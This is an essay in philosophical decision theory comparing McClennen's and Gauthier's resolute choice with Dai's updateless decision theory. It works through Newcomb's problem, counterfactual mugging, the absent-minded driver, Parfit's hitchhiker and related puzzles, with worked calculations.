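A causal decision theorist can test acts by holding Friday's deposit fixed and comparing people who accept the bill with people who refuse it. Those who accept always end up $1,000 richer. She can also test decision theories by giving people different ones before Friday and then letting the psychologist make his predictions. People whose theory tells them to refuse usually end up with a million dollars, and the others usually end up with $1,000. Both tests measure causal effects. Greene concludes that, for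 a causal decision theorist, the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about whether to test acts or theories, and that she can favour refusing the bill without adopting evidential decision theory.

A decision problem usually describes what the agent believes, but beliefs alone don't determine how much money anyone gets. Nozick wrote only that the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor. If that confidence is misplaced, one-boxers may not do well. Greene therefore specifies an idealized experiment in which the agent's credences match the objective chances and the agent can calculate without limit, so that mistakes about the world or a lack of time to think don't worsen the agent's results.

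A further condition is that the agent's theory must affect her payoffs only through what it leads her to do. If a demon killed everyone who followed causal decision theory, that would be no evidence against the theory, just as a flu drug isn't worse than a placebo because someone poisoned all the patients who took it. Newcomb's problem meets this condition, because the psychologist pays for predicted refusals, whatever reasoning leads to them. For the same reason, Greene rejects the reply that the psychologist rewards irrationality. Someone who judges acts by their effects should instead admit that rational people do worse here.

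Arif Ahmed's variant of the Death in Damascus problem is another example. Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will visit and waits for her there. For $1, she can choose the city by tossing a coin that Death cannot predict. About half of those who pay survive, and nearly all of those who don't pay die, so a theory that recommends paying does far better. It is less clear that an experiment on acts would support paying. Going to Damascus because of the coin seems to have the same effects as going there without it, except that she is a dollar poorer.

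Greene tests theories because she thinks an agent's rationality shouldn't keep her from her goals. False beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can all get in her way, but among people who don't differ in these respects, it would be odd if the most rational did worst. Someone who chooses afresh at every point can accept all of Greene's experimental results and still disagree about what the agent should do on Monday, because the experiments show only which theory is most beneficial to have. To reach a conclusion about the act, Greene also needs the claim that an act is rational when the most successful theory recommends it. MacAskill denies this claim when he judges acts and dispositions separately.

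Greene also suspects that no decision theory does best in every suitable experiment, so different theories may identify the rational act in different problems.

### Predictions made before the agent existed

A test of decision theories can start no earlier than the point at which the agent could have adopted one. The unforewarned agent meets this requirement. She hadn't heard of the psychologist before Friday, but she already had some way of making decisions, and he could base his prediction on it. If he had made the prediction before her birth, no theory she adopted could have affected it, so by causal standards she should accept the bill. One could still find that people who refuse are richer than people who accept, but Greene argues that this comparison would test whatever produced these people, an "agent generator", and not how rational they are.

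| | Heard before the prediction | First heard after it | Prediction made before her birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClennen's resolute chooser | refuses | accepts | accepts |
| User of a theory that passes Greene's test | refuses | refuses | accepts |
| Cohesive chooser, causal | refuses if *p* > 0.001 | refuses if *p* > 0.001 | accepts |
| Cohesive chooser, evidential | refuses | refuses | refuses |
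| Dai's updateless agent | refuses | refuses | refuses, if the prediction depends on her algorithm |

The first two rows assume that the agent judges plans and theories by what they cause.

Soares and Fallenstein give a reason to consider commitments from before the agent existed. They imagine a program that rewrites itself to follow, from then on, whatever policy would have had the best effects if adopted at the time of the rewrite. The program will do well in prediction problems that begin after the rewrite and badly in those that began before it. Anyone who has a copy of its original code can therefore exploit it, as the researcher does in retro blackmail. Greene could answer that a loss the program couldn't prevent doesn't make it irrational. That answer is easier to accept for people, whom hardly anyone predicts before birth, than for a program whose designers know that others may read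 its code before it first runs.

### Influence or independent discovery

Greene groups Gauthier, McClennen, Bratman and Meacham together because they all want a closer tie between rationality and success. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* cites the other three and presents cohesive decision theory, alongside their theories, as one of several rules that avoid Eve's disaster. McClennen's book is therefore a documented predecessor of cohesive decision theory, though Meacham reached the theory through an argument about binding and discussed its merits mostly in a long footnote.

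Dai's founding post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, has no such link to McClennen. Dai presents the theory as a synthesis of ideas from the online forum LessWrong with some new ones. The post mentions Yudkowsky's then unpublished timeless decision theory but no writer on resolute choice.

Dai's later recollections point to other origins. Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) begins with Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about what a woman should believe when she wakes without knowing whether she has woken before, and goes on to uncertainty about mathematics and the question of how to choose if all possible worlds exist. In the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai says that reasoning about one's place among observers was the original reason for thinking in an updateless direction. In March 2026 Dai added that the theory came partly from doubts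 about the independence axiom. Those doubts arose from uncertainty about which observer one is, and don't seem to have come from McClennen, who doubted the axiom because of people's attitudes to risk.

The dates also suggest that Dai and Meacham worked independently. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* lists a precursor that Dai posted to a mailing list in 1999 and a March 2006 email that Dai later called "a 2006 proto-UDT". Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging on March 19, 2009, and Dai's post followed on August 13. An early draft of Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) is dated May 20, twelve weeks before Dai's post. Meacham's published paper cites neither Dai nor Yudkowsky, and Dai's post doesn't mention Meacham.

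Cohesive decision theory is closer to an updateless version of causal or evidential decision theory than to the original version of updateless decision theory. A participant in an online discussion made this point in reply to another who had called it basically the original version, adding that it lacks the idea of choosing the output of an algorithm. Of the two ideas that Soares and Fallenstein find in Dai's theory, Meacham's theory includes choosing among policies but doesn't treat one's choice as the output of a procedure. Meacham also sketched an extension that assigns a strategy to every possible agent at once, so that different agents could coordinate, but it doesn't use algorithms either.

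Besides Gauthier, Soares and Fallenstein name Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne as forerunners. This shows who published first, but not that Dai had read any of them. Some influence may have reached Dai indirectly through the forum, where people came to discuss Gauthier. A post there, *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, names him as the academic defender of judging decision theories by their payoffs and presents Derek Parfit's objections to him. There isn't even this much evidence connecting McClennen to Dai, so he is a precursor of updateless decision theory only in the sense that he defended a similar view earlier.

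## Changed preferences, new evidence and predictors as sources of conflict

McClennen and Dai reached their views in different ways, but in many problems their agents do the same thing. The conditions that guarantee this are fairly easy to state, and the cases where the agents act differently show what can make a later choice conflict with a plan.

### When the two theories agree

Suppose a resolute agent adopts a plan at some moment, and compare her with an updateless agent who faces the same problem. They will act alike, whatever they observe, if four conditions hold:

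- The resolute agent's beliefs when she adopts the plan match the updateless agent's prior.
- Both have the same utility function, and it never changes.
- Both evaluate policies in the same way.
- Both choose from the same set of policies and break ties in the same way.

Let V(π) be the value of a policy π. V depends only on the agent's beliefs, utility function and way of evaluating policies, so it is the same function for both agents. The resolute agent adopts the available policy with the highest V and follows it when she observes *e*. The updateless agent looks for the available policy with the highest V and does what it prescribes for *e*. Both maximize the same function over the same set of policies, so they arrive at the same policy and the same act.

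This proof doesn't require expected utility or conditionalization, and it allows the payoffs on one branch to depend on what the agent would do on another. The earlier result that plans stay best needed all three restrictions because it concerned an agent who re-evaluates its plan after each observation and acts on the new evaluation. The resolute agent doesn't act on a new evaluation, and the updateless agent's evaluation never changes.

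The proposition therefore covers both McClennen's cases and Dai's. Someone who hears about counterfactual mugging before the toss and the forecast will plan to pay, because the plan is worth $450. If she is resolute, she will pay when the coin lands heads. Similarly, an updateless agent that ranked policies by Buchak's rule would take the sure thing in the Allais tree, even if it had never planned to. Dai's own agent would gamble there, but only because it maximizes expected utility.

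The proposition also assumes that the resolute agent has adopted a plan, which the unforewarned agent on her way to the bank had not. Even with a plan, a resolute agent can choose differently from an updateless one if any of the four conditions fails.

### When tastes change

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he changes his mind and begs her to.

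If his ideals do fade, he opposes the plan because he now ranks the outcomes in the opposite order. This can happen even if he has learned nothing unexpected and nobody has predicted what he would do.

The updateless rule weights utilities by prior probabilities, but it takes the utility function as given. Unlike a program with one permanent goal, the Russian has at least two candidate utility functions, so the theory has to be supplemented before it yields a recommendation for him.

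Suppose that at 25 he cares only about how much of the land the peasants get, and at 50 only about how much he keeps. Each tenth of the estate is worth 1 to him, and legal costs will use up three tenths if he signs the document.

| | Value to him at 25 | Value to him at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the document | 7 | 0 |
| Don't sign, and later give everything away | 10 | 0 |
| Don't sign, and later give eight tenths away | 8 | 2 |
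| Don't sign, and later keep everything | 0 | 10 |

One option is to judge all his choices by the values he holds at one age. If that age is 25, an updateless Russian leaves the document unsigned and gives everything away at 50, whatever he then wants. But it is hard to say why 25 is the right age. At ten, he may have wanted to be a cavalry officer with a large estate. The rule also applies when someone's values improve. A callous heir who comes to care about the peasants at 50 would have to keep his land because at 25 he wanted to keep it.

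Another option is for the Russian to judge each act by the values he has when he performs it. The older man then keeps everything, and the younger man, foreseeing this, signs the document. He behaves like a sophisticated chooser about his tastes but is still updateless about evidence, so he would pay in counterfactual mugging. Meacham's second version of cohesive decision theory, which uses the agent's current utilities, works in much the same way.

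One could instead combine both sets of values in a single function, with weight *k* on those he has at 25 and 1 − *k* on those he has at 50. Giving everything away is then worth 10*k* and keeping everything 10(1 − *k*), so he should give it all away if *k* is above 1/2 and keep it all if *k* is below 1/2. But the theory doesn't specify how to choose *k*.

The last option is to treat the later self as another agent, which is close to how Parfit's Russian sees it. He asks his wife to regard the man who has lost these ideals as someone else, and she may conclude that this man cannot release her from a promise she made to her young husband.

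If the older man and his younger self are separate agents, the older man is in the position of Parfit's hitchhiker and the younger man is the driver. The younger man will leave the document unsigned only if he expects the peasants to get more than seven tenths of the land without it. Suppose he has probability *q* of correctly predicting whether the older man would give away eight tenths or keep everything. By the older man's values, before he knows whether the document exists, a policy of giving is worth 2*q*. A policy of keeping is worth 10(1 − *q*), because he gets the whole estate only when his younger self misjudges him. Giving is better if *q* is above 5/6.

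So an updateless man of 50 might give away most of his estate although he no longer cares about the peasants. But this would happen only if, at 25, he was unusually good at predicting his character at 50. If his predictions at that age are right less than five times in six, the older man should keep the land whenever he gets the chance.

Resolute choice doesn't need a forecast of this kind. It depends on what the Russian resolved to do at 25 and whether he can do it. By his values at 25, the best plan is to skip the document and give everything away. But McClennen wants the later self to have a stake in the plan, and giving everything away is no better for the Russian at 50 than having signed. A plan to give away eight tenths is better than the document by his values at both ages, so McClennen can defend it more easily. The callous heir is free to be generous if he never resolved to keep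 the land, because only an actual resolution would bind him.

### When evidence arrives before the plan

Now suppose the agent's tastes stay the same but she learns something before she makes her plan. In a variant of counterfactual mugging, the coin has landed, but the predictor has not yet looked at it or made a forecast. A witness, who is right 95% of the time whichever way the coin lands, tells the agent that it landed heads. She hears the rules only after this report. On tails, the predictor will pay her $1,000 if it forecasts that she would pay $100 after hearing the witness report heads and then seeing heads for herself.

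A resolute agent makes her plan with the beliefs she has after hearing the witness. For her, a plan to pay is worth

0.95 × (−100) + 0.05 × 1,000 = −$45

so she plans to refuse, and does. An updateless agent gives tails its original weight of 1/2. The chance that the coin lands heads and the witness reports it correctly is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, so compared with refusing in that situation, a policy of paying is worth

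0.475 × (−100) + 0.5 × 1,000 = $452.50

and she pays. Most of her expected gain comes from worlds where the coin landed tails and the witness said so. The resolute agent ruled those worlds out before she started to plan.

If she had heard the rules before the witness spoke, she would have made the same plan as the updateless agent and carried it out. A resolute agent is therefore updateless only about what she learns after making her plan, since the plan already reflects what she learned earlier.

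### Different ways of evaluating a policy

Two agents with the same prior, utility function and set of policies can still disagree about how good a policy is because they have different attitudes to risk. Suppose the reward in the original mugging is only $200, the predictor is perfect and a dollar is worth one unit of utility. An updateless agent who maximizes expected utility values paying at 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 200 = 50, so she pays. An updateless agent who follows Buchak's rule with r(*p*) = *p*² starts from the worst outcome, −100, and adds 0.5² times the 300-unit difference between the outcomes. She values paying at −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25, so she refuses, and would pay only if the reward exceeded $300. Both agents judge the policy from before the toss, without updating on anything.

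They may also disagree about what else would be different if they followed another policy. Suppose a resolute person hears about Newcomb's problem after the predictor has made its forecast, but early enough to make a plan before she reaches the boxes. If she evaluates plans causally, planning to take both boxes is better by $1,000, for the same reason that taking both is. She plans to take both boxes and then does, so planning ahead and being resolute have made no difference. If she evaluates plans evidentially, she plans to take one box, because adopting that plan is good evidence that the opaque box is full.

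This is the general form of the genes example in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, where any planner who has already been born is too late to affect her genes. The paper adds that one could, in principle, judge policies from before the agent's birth and imagine her setting her own genes. From that standpoint, the causal standard also favours one-boxing.

| When the agent judges her policies | Causal planner | Evidential planner |
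|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor examines her | one box | one box |
| After the forecast, before she reaches the boxes | both boxes | one box |
| After her birth, if the forecast depends on her genes | both boxes | one box |
| Before her birth, imagining that she can set her genes | one box | one box |

The evidential answer is the same in every row. It agrees with the causal answer if one judges from a time early enough that the agent's policy causes everything that depends on it.

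*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes an updateless causal decision theorist who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. This seems to conflict with the second row only because she is imagining a different change. In an ordinary causal graph, each node is a variable, such as the forecast or the decision, and arrows run from causes to effects. A mechanised graph adds a second node for each variable, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism for a decision is the agent's decision rule, which in these one-decision problems amounts to her policy.

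In one graph of Newcomb's problem, the forecast depends on the agent's decision rule. An updateless causal agent asks what would happen if that rule were different, and the forecast changes with it. An agent who starts planning only after the prediction asks what would happen if she made a new resolution today, which cannot change the rule the predictor has already examined. If genes shaped both the rule and the forecast, a different rule would not change the forecast, and even the updateless causal agent would take both boxes.

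### Three separate operations

The transparent boxes show why comparing policies is not enough to make an agent updateless. Suppose she sees that box B is full and compares two rules for that situation, taking only B or taking both. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, her rule affects the chance that B was full, which is 99% if she would take only B and 1% if she would take both. But if she conditions on seeing a full box, the chance becomes 100% under either rule. She then compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both.

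MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent who wants to act as she would have committed herself to act must choose among decision rules and stop conditioning on what she has observed. They find it hard to think of a reasonable problem in which choosing a rule while still conditioning on the observation gives a different answer from choosing an act.

Setting the observation aside is not enough either, at least for a causal decision theorist. If she compares acts, she treats the chance that B is full as independent of what she now does, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever that chance is. Only the combination makes her leave the $1,000 behind:

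| Causal decision theorist, on seeing that B is full | Conditions on the full box | Sets the observation aside |
|---|---|---|
| Compares acts | takes both | takes both |
| Compares decision rules | takes both | takes B only |

Thinking of oneself as the output of an algorithm doesn't remove the need for this. According to MacDermott and colleagues, a functional decision theorist who conditioned on her observations would take one box in the original Newcomb's problem but both boxes in the transparent version.

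They also give a reason to think that accurate forecasts must be about rules. Suppose the predictor fills B if and only if it forecasts that she will take only B, without specifying what she will see. She could then adopt the rule "take only B when it is empty, and take both boxes when it is full". Whatever the predictor forecast, she would prove it wrong, so it could not be reliable. If it instead forecasts only how she would respond to a full box, there is no contradiction.

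Comparing whole policies, setting evidence aside in the comparison, and acting on the result are three separate operations. An agent could do the first two, agree that taking only B is the best policy, and still take both boxes when she sees the money. MacAskill, who judges dispositions and acts separately, recommends roughly this.

Resolute choice is mainly about carrying out a plan, while updatelessness is mainly about setting evidence aside. The resolute agent who heard from the witness compared whole plans and carried out the best one, but she didn't set the witness's report aside. Dai's original algorithm, UDT 1, set its evidence aside but compared single outputs, so two copies of it could fail to coordinate.

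The third operation is also easier for an updateless agent, who can forget which policy she chose and work it out again whenever she has to act. She will get the same answer each time because her prior and her utility function haven't changed. A resolute agent who overrides her present preference has to remember her plan, since she may get a different answer if she repeats the comparison with her new beliefs or tastes.

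This changes the objection that people can't carry out their resolutions. For an updateless agent, the doubt is whether she can keep giving tails half the weight when she can see that the coin landed heads. Someone might manage this easily in a calculation but be unable to do it when she has to hand over the money.

### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver problem, there is no predictor and the driver's preferences don't change. He sits in a bar planning his trip home. Since he can't tell the exits apart, his plan can only be a single probability, *p*, of driving on at any exit he comes to. He gets a payoff of 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second, and 1 for driving past both.

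He turns off at the first exit with probability 1 − *p*, turns off at the second with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and passes both with probability *p*². The plan is therefore worth

V(*p*) = 0 × (1 − *p*) + 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The slope of this function is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3. The best plan is to drive on with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

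Now he reaches an exit. If he follows this plan, then in every three trips he comes to the first exit three times and the second exit twice, on average. It seems natural for him to think that he is at the first exit with probability 3/5 and at the second with probability 2/5. Suppose he reconsiders *p* with these beliefs. From the first exit, the rest of the trip is worth 4*p* − 3*p*², as before. From the second, it is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*. His expected payoff is

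3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*)

His original plan gives him 1.6 by this standard, but *p* = 1/3 gives him 1.8, so he wants to abandon the plan.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in 1997 that the driver has miscounted what he controls. He can decide only what to do at the exit in front of him, and should take what he does at the other exit as given. Suppose he expects to drive on with probability 2/3 there. If he is at the first exit, driving on is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he drives on now with probability *p*, his expected payoff is

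3/5 × 2*p* + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*) = 1.6

The terms in *p* cancel, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. If he instead expected to drive on less than two-thirds of the time, he would prefer to drive on now, and if he expected to drive on more often than that, he would prefer to turn off.

On this analysis, a causal decision theorist can choose afresh at each exit and still follow the best plan. A driver who thinks evidentially has more difficulty doing this, because he will tend to treat his choice at one exit as a sign of his choice at the other, which leads back to the first calculation and to *p* = 1/3. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the causal decision theorist's later choice went against the plan that looked best before the forecast.

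*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* uses the driver's kind of uncertainty to deal with predictors. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by simulating the agent, and she thinks it equally likely that she is the simulation or the real person. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. One-boxing is then better, even by the causal standard, by

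0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

The same approach works for a predictor that is right only 75% of the time, which one can model as simulating the agent half the time and guessing at random otherwise. If the agent counts possible copies of herself the way the driver counted exits, she thinks she is the simulation with probability 1/3, and one-boxing is still better by about $332,667 in expectation.

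The calculation works only if the simulated agent cares about what the real one wins. A purely selfish agent gains nothing from getting the box filled if she is the simulation, and she loses $1,000 by taking one box if she is real, so she takes both.

In other problems, a slight change in the agent's policy abruptly changes what a predictor does, and in some of these no reasonable belief about who or where she is would lead a causal decision theorist to the best policy. Even where the method works, it may also allow worse policies. A chooser who takes her other choices as given can keep to one of these, like the agent who settled for $10 when she could have had $20.

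Resolute and updateless drivers need none of this, because both compare plans by V(*p*), which doesn't depend on which exit they have reached. Both therefore drive on with probability 2/3, as the proposition implies. But the resolute driver has to remember what he decided in the bar. A driver who forgets that too can work out what to do from V(*p*) at an exit only if he is updateless.

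## Whether the self who acts must gain from the plan

McClennen's agent and Dai's can follow the same policy for different reasons. McClennen defends carrying out a plan when doing so is better for the agent by her standards both when she made it and when she acts. Gauthier came to require that carrying it out leave her better off than if she had never committed. Dai's agent considers only whether the policy was best by its prior, so it pays in counterfactual mugging even though it gets nothing on the branch where it pays.

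### Cooperation between earlier and later selves

McClennen (1993) defends resoluteness only as cooperation, in which each of the agent's selves does better than she would have done if they had failed to coordinate. His baseline is what a sophisticated chooser would end up with. He mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that resoluteness is simply a way for an earlier self to tyrannize over later ones.

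*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) has a simple example. Someone on a coffee break can watch no television, one episode or two. Her ranking changes once she has seen the first episode:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the break | one episode | none | two |
| After the first episode | two | one | none |

A sophisticated chooser foresees that after one episode she would watch a second, so she doesn't watch any. A resolute chooser watches one and goes back to work. Her earlier and later selves both rank one episode above none, so the plan meets McClennen's condition. The condition doesn't require the plan to be the later self's favourite, and in this case she would rather watch a second episode.

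The same paper questions whether this is cooperation. If the two selves are like separate people, the later one never agreed to anything. She is like a farmer who comes back from a rest to find that a neighbour has harvested the other half of his field, hoping for help in return. The farmer has gained, but he has no self-interested reason to repay a favour he didn't ask for. If the two selves are one person, she has changed her mind, and it is hard to see why she should still act on a preference she has dropped. Similarly, a farmer who promised to help his neighbour would have no reason to insist on helping if the neighbour came to dislike him and wanted to work alone.

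The second half of this objection applies only when the agent's preferences between outcomes change. Parfit's hitchhiker wants the same things in the city as in the desert, and Gauthier's test suits cases like hers better than it suits the coffee break.

### Gauthier's later test

In Gauthier's main example, which he adapts from David Hume, two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart. The farmer whose crop ripens first is about to retire to Florida, so she will lose nothing later by cheating her neighbour. Suppose harvesting alone is worth 5 to her, exchanging help is worth 8, and getting help without returning it is worth 10. Her neighbour will help only if she sincerely assures him that she will help in return, and he can tell whether she is sincere. If she always does what is best for her from that point on, she knows she won't return the help, so she can't give a sincere assurance.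 She therefore harvests alone and gets 5.

Gauthier argues that she should help him when her turn comes, because 8 is more than 5. When an agent has committed herself, she compares how well her life will go if she keeps the commitment with how well it would have gone if she had made none. She keeps the commitment if doing so is at least as good. Otherwise, the commitment has turned out to be foolish, and she does whatever is best from then on. She makes both estimates with the information she has when she acts.

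An agent can have reason to keep a commitment even if she could have made a better one. Suppose she offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50. If it is worth more than $100 to her, she should still pay the $100, since she is better off than if she had made no offer. Nobody would trade with her if they knew she backed out of every bargain she could have improved on. But if she rashly promises to meet someone and then remembers she needs the time to prepare for an important interview, she may break the promise.

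Gauthier once held a view much closer to Dai's, on which an agent should carry out a commitment if making it was rational given what she knew at the time. Gauthier explains the change with threats and with a riskier version of the harvest. In that version, after the neighbour has helped, there is a 20% chance that returning the help will leave the farmer with 0 instead of 8. Before she knows whether she will be unlucky, an unconditional assurance is worth

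0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4

which is more than the 5 she gets alone. If she is unlucky, though, helping leaves her with 0, so the later test tells her not to help. The neighbour can foresee this. An assurance that holds only if she is lucky is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to him, and he gets 9 by working alone. He therefore refuses to help, and both of them miss a deal that would have been good for both in advance.

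An updateless farmer would return the help even when unlucky. Gauthier objects that she has since learned that giving the assurance left her worse off. He accepts that his test will sometimes prevent people from making commitments that would benefit them. In his view, no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent who follows it will expect to do best from every point in time.

### Applying the test

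We can apply Gauthier's test to Dai's problems by assuming that the agent commits early enough to affect any forecast, and that without the commitment she would choose afresh at every point.

| Case | If she carries out the policy | If she had never committed | What the test allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | $999,000 | $10,000 on average | paying the driver |
| Toxin puzzle, the next morning | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | $0 | drinking the toxin |
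| Transparent boxes, with B full | $1,000,000 | $11,000 on average | leaving the $1,000 |
| The sleeper woken to cut off her leg | 70 | 0.1 on average | cutting it off |
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | −$100 | $0 | keeping the $100 |
| Blackmail sent by mistake | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 | paying the blackmailer |
| Bomb, with the bomb in Left | death by burning | −$100 | taking Right |

In the first four cases, the agent has already received something worth more than what she now gives up, and she probably wouldn't have received it without the commitment. The hitchhiker, for example, loses $1,000 but is alive. In the last three, chance or a mistaken forecast has put her in the situation where the policy does badly, though it would have benefited her in other situations.

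In Kavka's toxin puzzle, the agent who drinks clearly gains from her plan if she has to expect to drink the toxin in order to intend to. Her policy for the morning then determines whether she gets the million, much as the hitchhiker's policy for the city determines whether the driver rescues her. Gauthier adds that most people would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in their mouths set to release the toxin in the morning, if that were the only way to convince the billionaire. He reasons that if a million dollars is worth a bad night as well as a day's illness, it must be worth the illness alone, so the agent should simply make up her mind to drink.

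The argument shows that she would do well to be someone who drinks. But a person who has made up her mind can still pour the toxin away in the morning, unlike the person strapped to the couch, who has no decision left to make. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, denies that a rational intention makes the intended act rational, and Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticizes both Gauthier's and McClennen's attempts to connect the two. Gauthier replies that one should judge a way of deliberating by what it makes available to the agent as well as by the acts it leads to, but a critic who judges every act separately will not accept that standard.

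Blackmail fails the test for the same reason that threats usually do. In another of Gauthier's examples, two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane, and one threatens to let it fall apart if the other stops helping. If the threat fails and she carries it out, she has no usable lane. Had she never made the threat, she would have maintained the lane alone, which she prefers. Parfit (2001) describes a man who makes himself ignore threats so that nobody can enslave him. By bad luck, someone then threatens to blow them both up unless the first man hands over a coconut. Gauthier's earlier view implied that it would be rational to refuse and die. Under his revised view, it is rational to act on a disposition only while one has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better, so the man should give up the coconut.

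### What a resolute theorist can accept

A resolute theorist who adopts Gauthier's test can therefore agree with Dai about the hitchhiker, the toxin and the full box, but not about counterfactual mugging, Bomb or the mistaken blackmail. McClennen's condition gives the same results if the comparison is with an agent who can't bind herself. Both before and after the rescue, the hitchhiker would rather be rescued and pay than be left in the desert. In the mugging, planning to pay is better before the toss, but after heads the agent who pays is worse off than if she had planned to refuse.

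This agreement may not require an actual resolution. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* cites a footnote in which McClennen leaves open whether an agent who never made a resolution could still take into account what she would have resolved if she had considered the matter. Greene's resolute chooser is stricter, and accepts the $1,000 bill because she first heard of the offer on Monday. But McClennen resists separating resolute choice from its practical benefits. If he allowed hypothetical resolutions and kept the requirement of gain, an agent who first learned about the transparent boxes when she saw them full could leave the $1,000 behind, but she would still have no reason to pay in the mugging.

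The test looks less strict when applied to general policies. Gauthier allows a firm to have a policy of retaliating against competitors who cut their prices. Even if retaliating is a bad move on some occasion, the firm can still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Similarly, suppose an agent has a policy of paying in every counterfactual mugging and has already won $1,000 in one. If the next coin lands heads and she pays, she passes the test because she is still $900 ahead of someone who never had the policy. She also passes if she has won nothing so far but expects one more game, since paying now leaves her with an expected −100 + 450 = $350.

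The result of Gauthier's test therefore depends a great deal on how broadly she describes her policy. An updateless agent has a single policy for every situation she could face, and it may have got her rescued from a desert last year. If so, she is still far better off after losing $100 in a mugging than she would be with no policy, and paying would pass the test even if she never plays again. A critic will say that the policy that rescued her is separate from the policy of paying in muggings, and that she would have done better with only the first. Gauthier's test can't by itself rule out the wider policy on those grounds, because it compares her policy with having none, not with the best alternative. It does rule out policies that would, on some occasion, lose the agent more than she could ever gain from them. Gauthier calls threats of this kind apocalyptic, and taking Left in Bomb is an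 equally clear case.

### The price of being bound

McClennen's condition is harder to apply to the Allais tree, where the agent prefers the sure thing at the start and the gamble once she reaches the choice. His example of each self doing better uses a tree where the agent's preferences between outcomes change. There, she can pay someone else a small fee to carry out the plan. Both selves want to keep the fee, so both do better if she carries out the plan herself.

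In the Allais tree, a resolute chooser's later self is also better off, by the 0.005 fee, than the later self of a sophisticated chooser who paid to be bound. But she is about 0.65 worse off than the later self of a sophisticated chooser who was never offered a way to be bound and therefore gambles.

The other cases can also be compared with both alternatives. Suppose the hitchhiker and the person facing the mugging could each have paid $5 beforehand to be bound. Each row gives the position of the self who has to act:

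| | Carries out the plan unaided | Paid to be bound | Neither bound nor resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, in the city | $999,000 | $998,995 | $10,000 on average |
| Irene, tempted to give up her diet | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Allais chooser, at the choice | 1 | 0.995 | 1.65 |
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | −$100 | −$105 | $0 |

The hitchhiker does better than both an unbound agent and one who paid to be bound, while the other three agents do better only than the one who paid. A resolute theorist who defends taking the sure thing in the Allais tree because it saves the fee can defend paying in the mugging the same way, provided that the agent could have bought the binding before the toss and the forecast. A theorist who compares the resolute chooser with an unbound one has to give up both defences.

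Using the fee is a problem because it makes the right choice depend on whether somebody was selling a service that the resolute chooser never buys. Irene should then stick to her diet if a dentist in town would have wired her jaw shut, but not otherwise. McClennen could reply that her later self has escaped something worse only if there was such a dentist, but by the time she is tempted, no dentist threatens her in either case.

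Without the fee, the Allais tree is in one respect a weaker case than the mugging. On the 0.89 branch, the agent gets 1 whatever she planned to do at the choice, so the resolute plan doesn't benefit her there either. Its advantage of 0.0099 exists only when she evaluates it before the chance event. In the mugging, paying makes the agent on the tails branch $1,000 richer.

A resolute chooser who, like Machina's agent, is sensitive to the whole tree avoids the problem because her evaluation doesn't change when she reaches the choice. Taking the sure thing is still better by her present standards than gambling or having paid to be bound. But then she no longer has two selves with conflicting preferences, so she doesn't need McClennen's account of cooperation.

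McClennen also wanted to avoid relying on what an agent happens to value. He says that a resolute person sees what she gains by carrying out her plans, and so behaves *as if* she valued doing so. He would regard a brute taste for keeping plans as an ad hoc assumption. Machina's agent has an attitude towards risk in general, not a taste for keeping plans, so this objection is less damaging to her, but she would still need to explain why a risk that is now over should affect what she does next.

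### Caring about the other branches

Updateless agents can give a similar answer. An agent who cares about every world her prior covers gains something by paying in the mugging, because she makes the tails world better. She doesn't have to care about the two worlds equally. If she gives the heads world a weight of 1 and the tails world a weight of *c*, paying is worth −100 + 1,000*c*, so she pays whenever *c* is above 1/10.

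In Parfit's hitchhiker, Gauthier's agent pays the driver because she can see that her commitment to pay saved her life. An updateless agent pays because she compares policies across all the worlds, including those in which the driver leaves her in the desert. That comparison also applies to counterfactual mugging, where her own history contains no benefit.

Many people would say they don't care about a world where the coin landed tails once they know it landed heads. Dai accepts that this explains much of the resistance to his theory. An updateless agent can value some people, copies or worlds more than others, but the weights have to stay the same whatever she observes. If there are two copies of her, she can consistently care more about copy 1, as long as she would still do so on discovering that she was copy 2. A selfish person would instead care most about whichever copy she turned out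 to be. Philosophers call values that depend on one's own position indexical, and updateless decision theory does not accommodate them.

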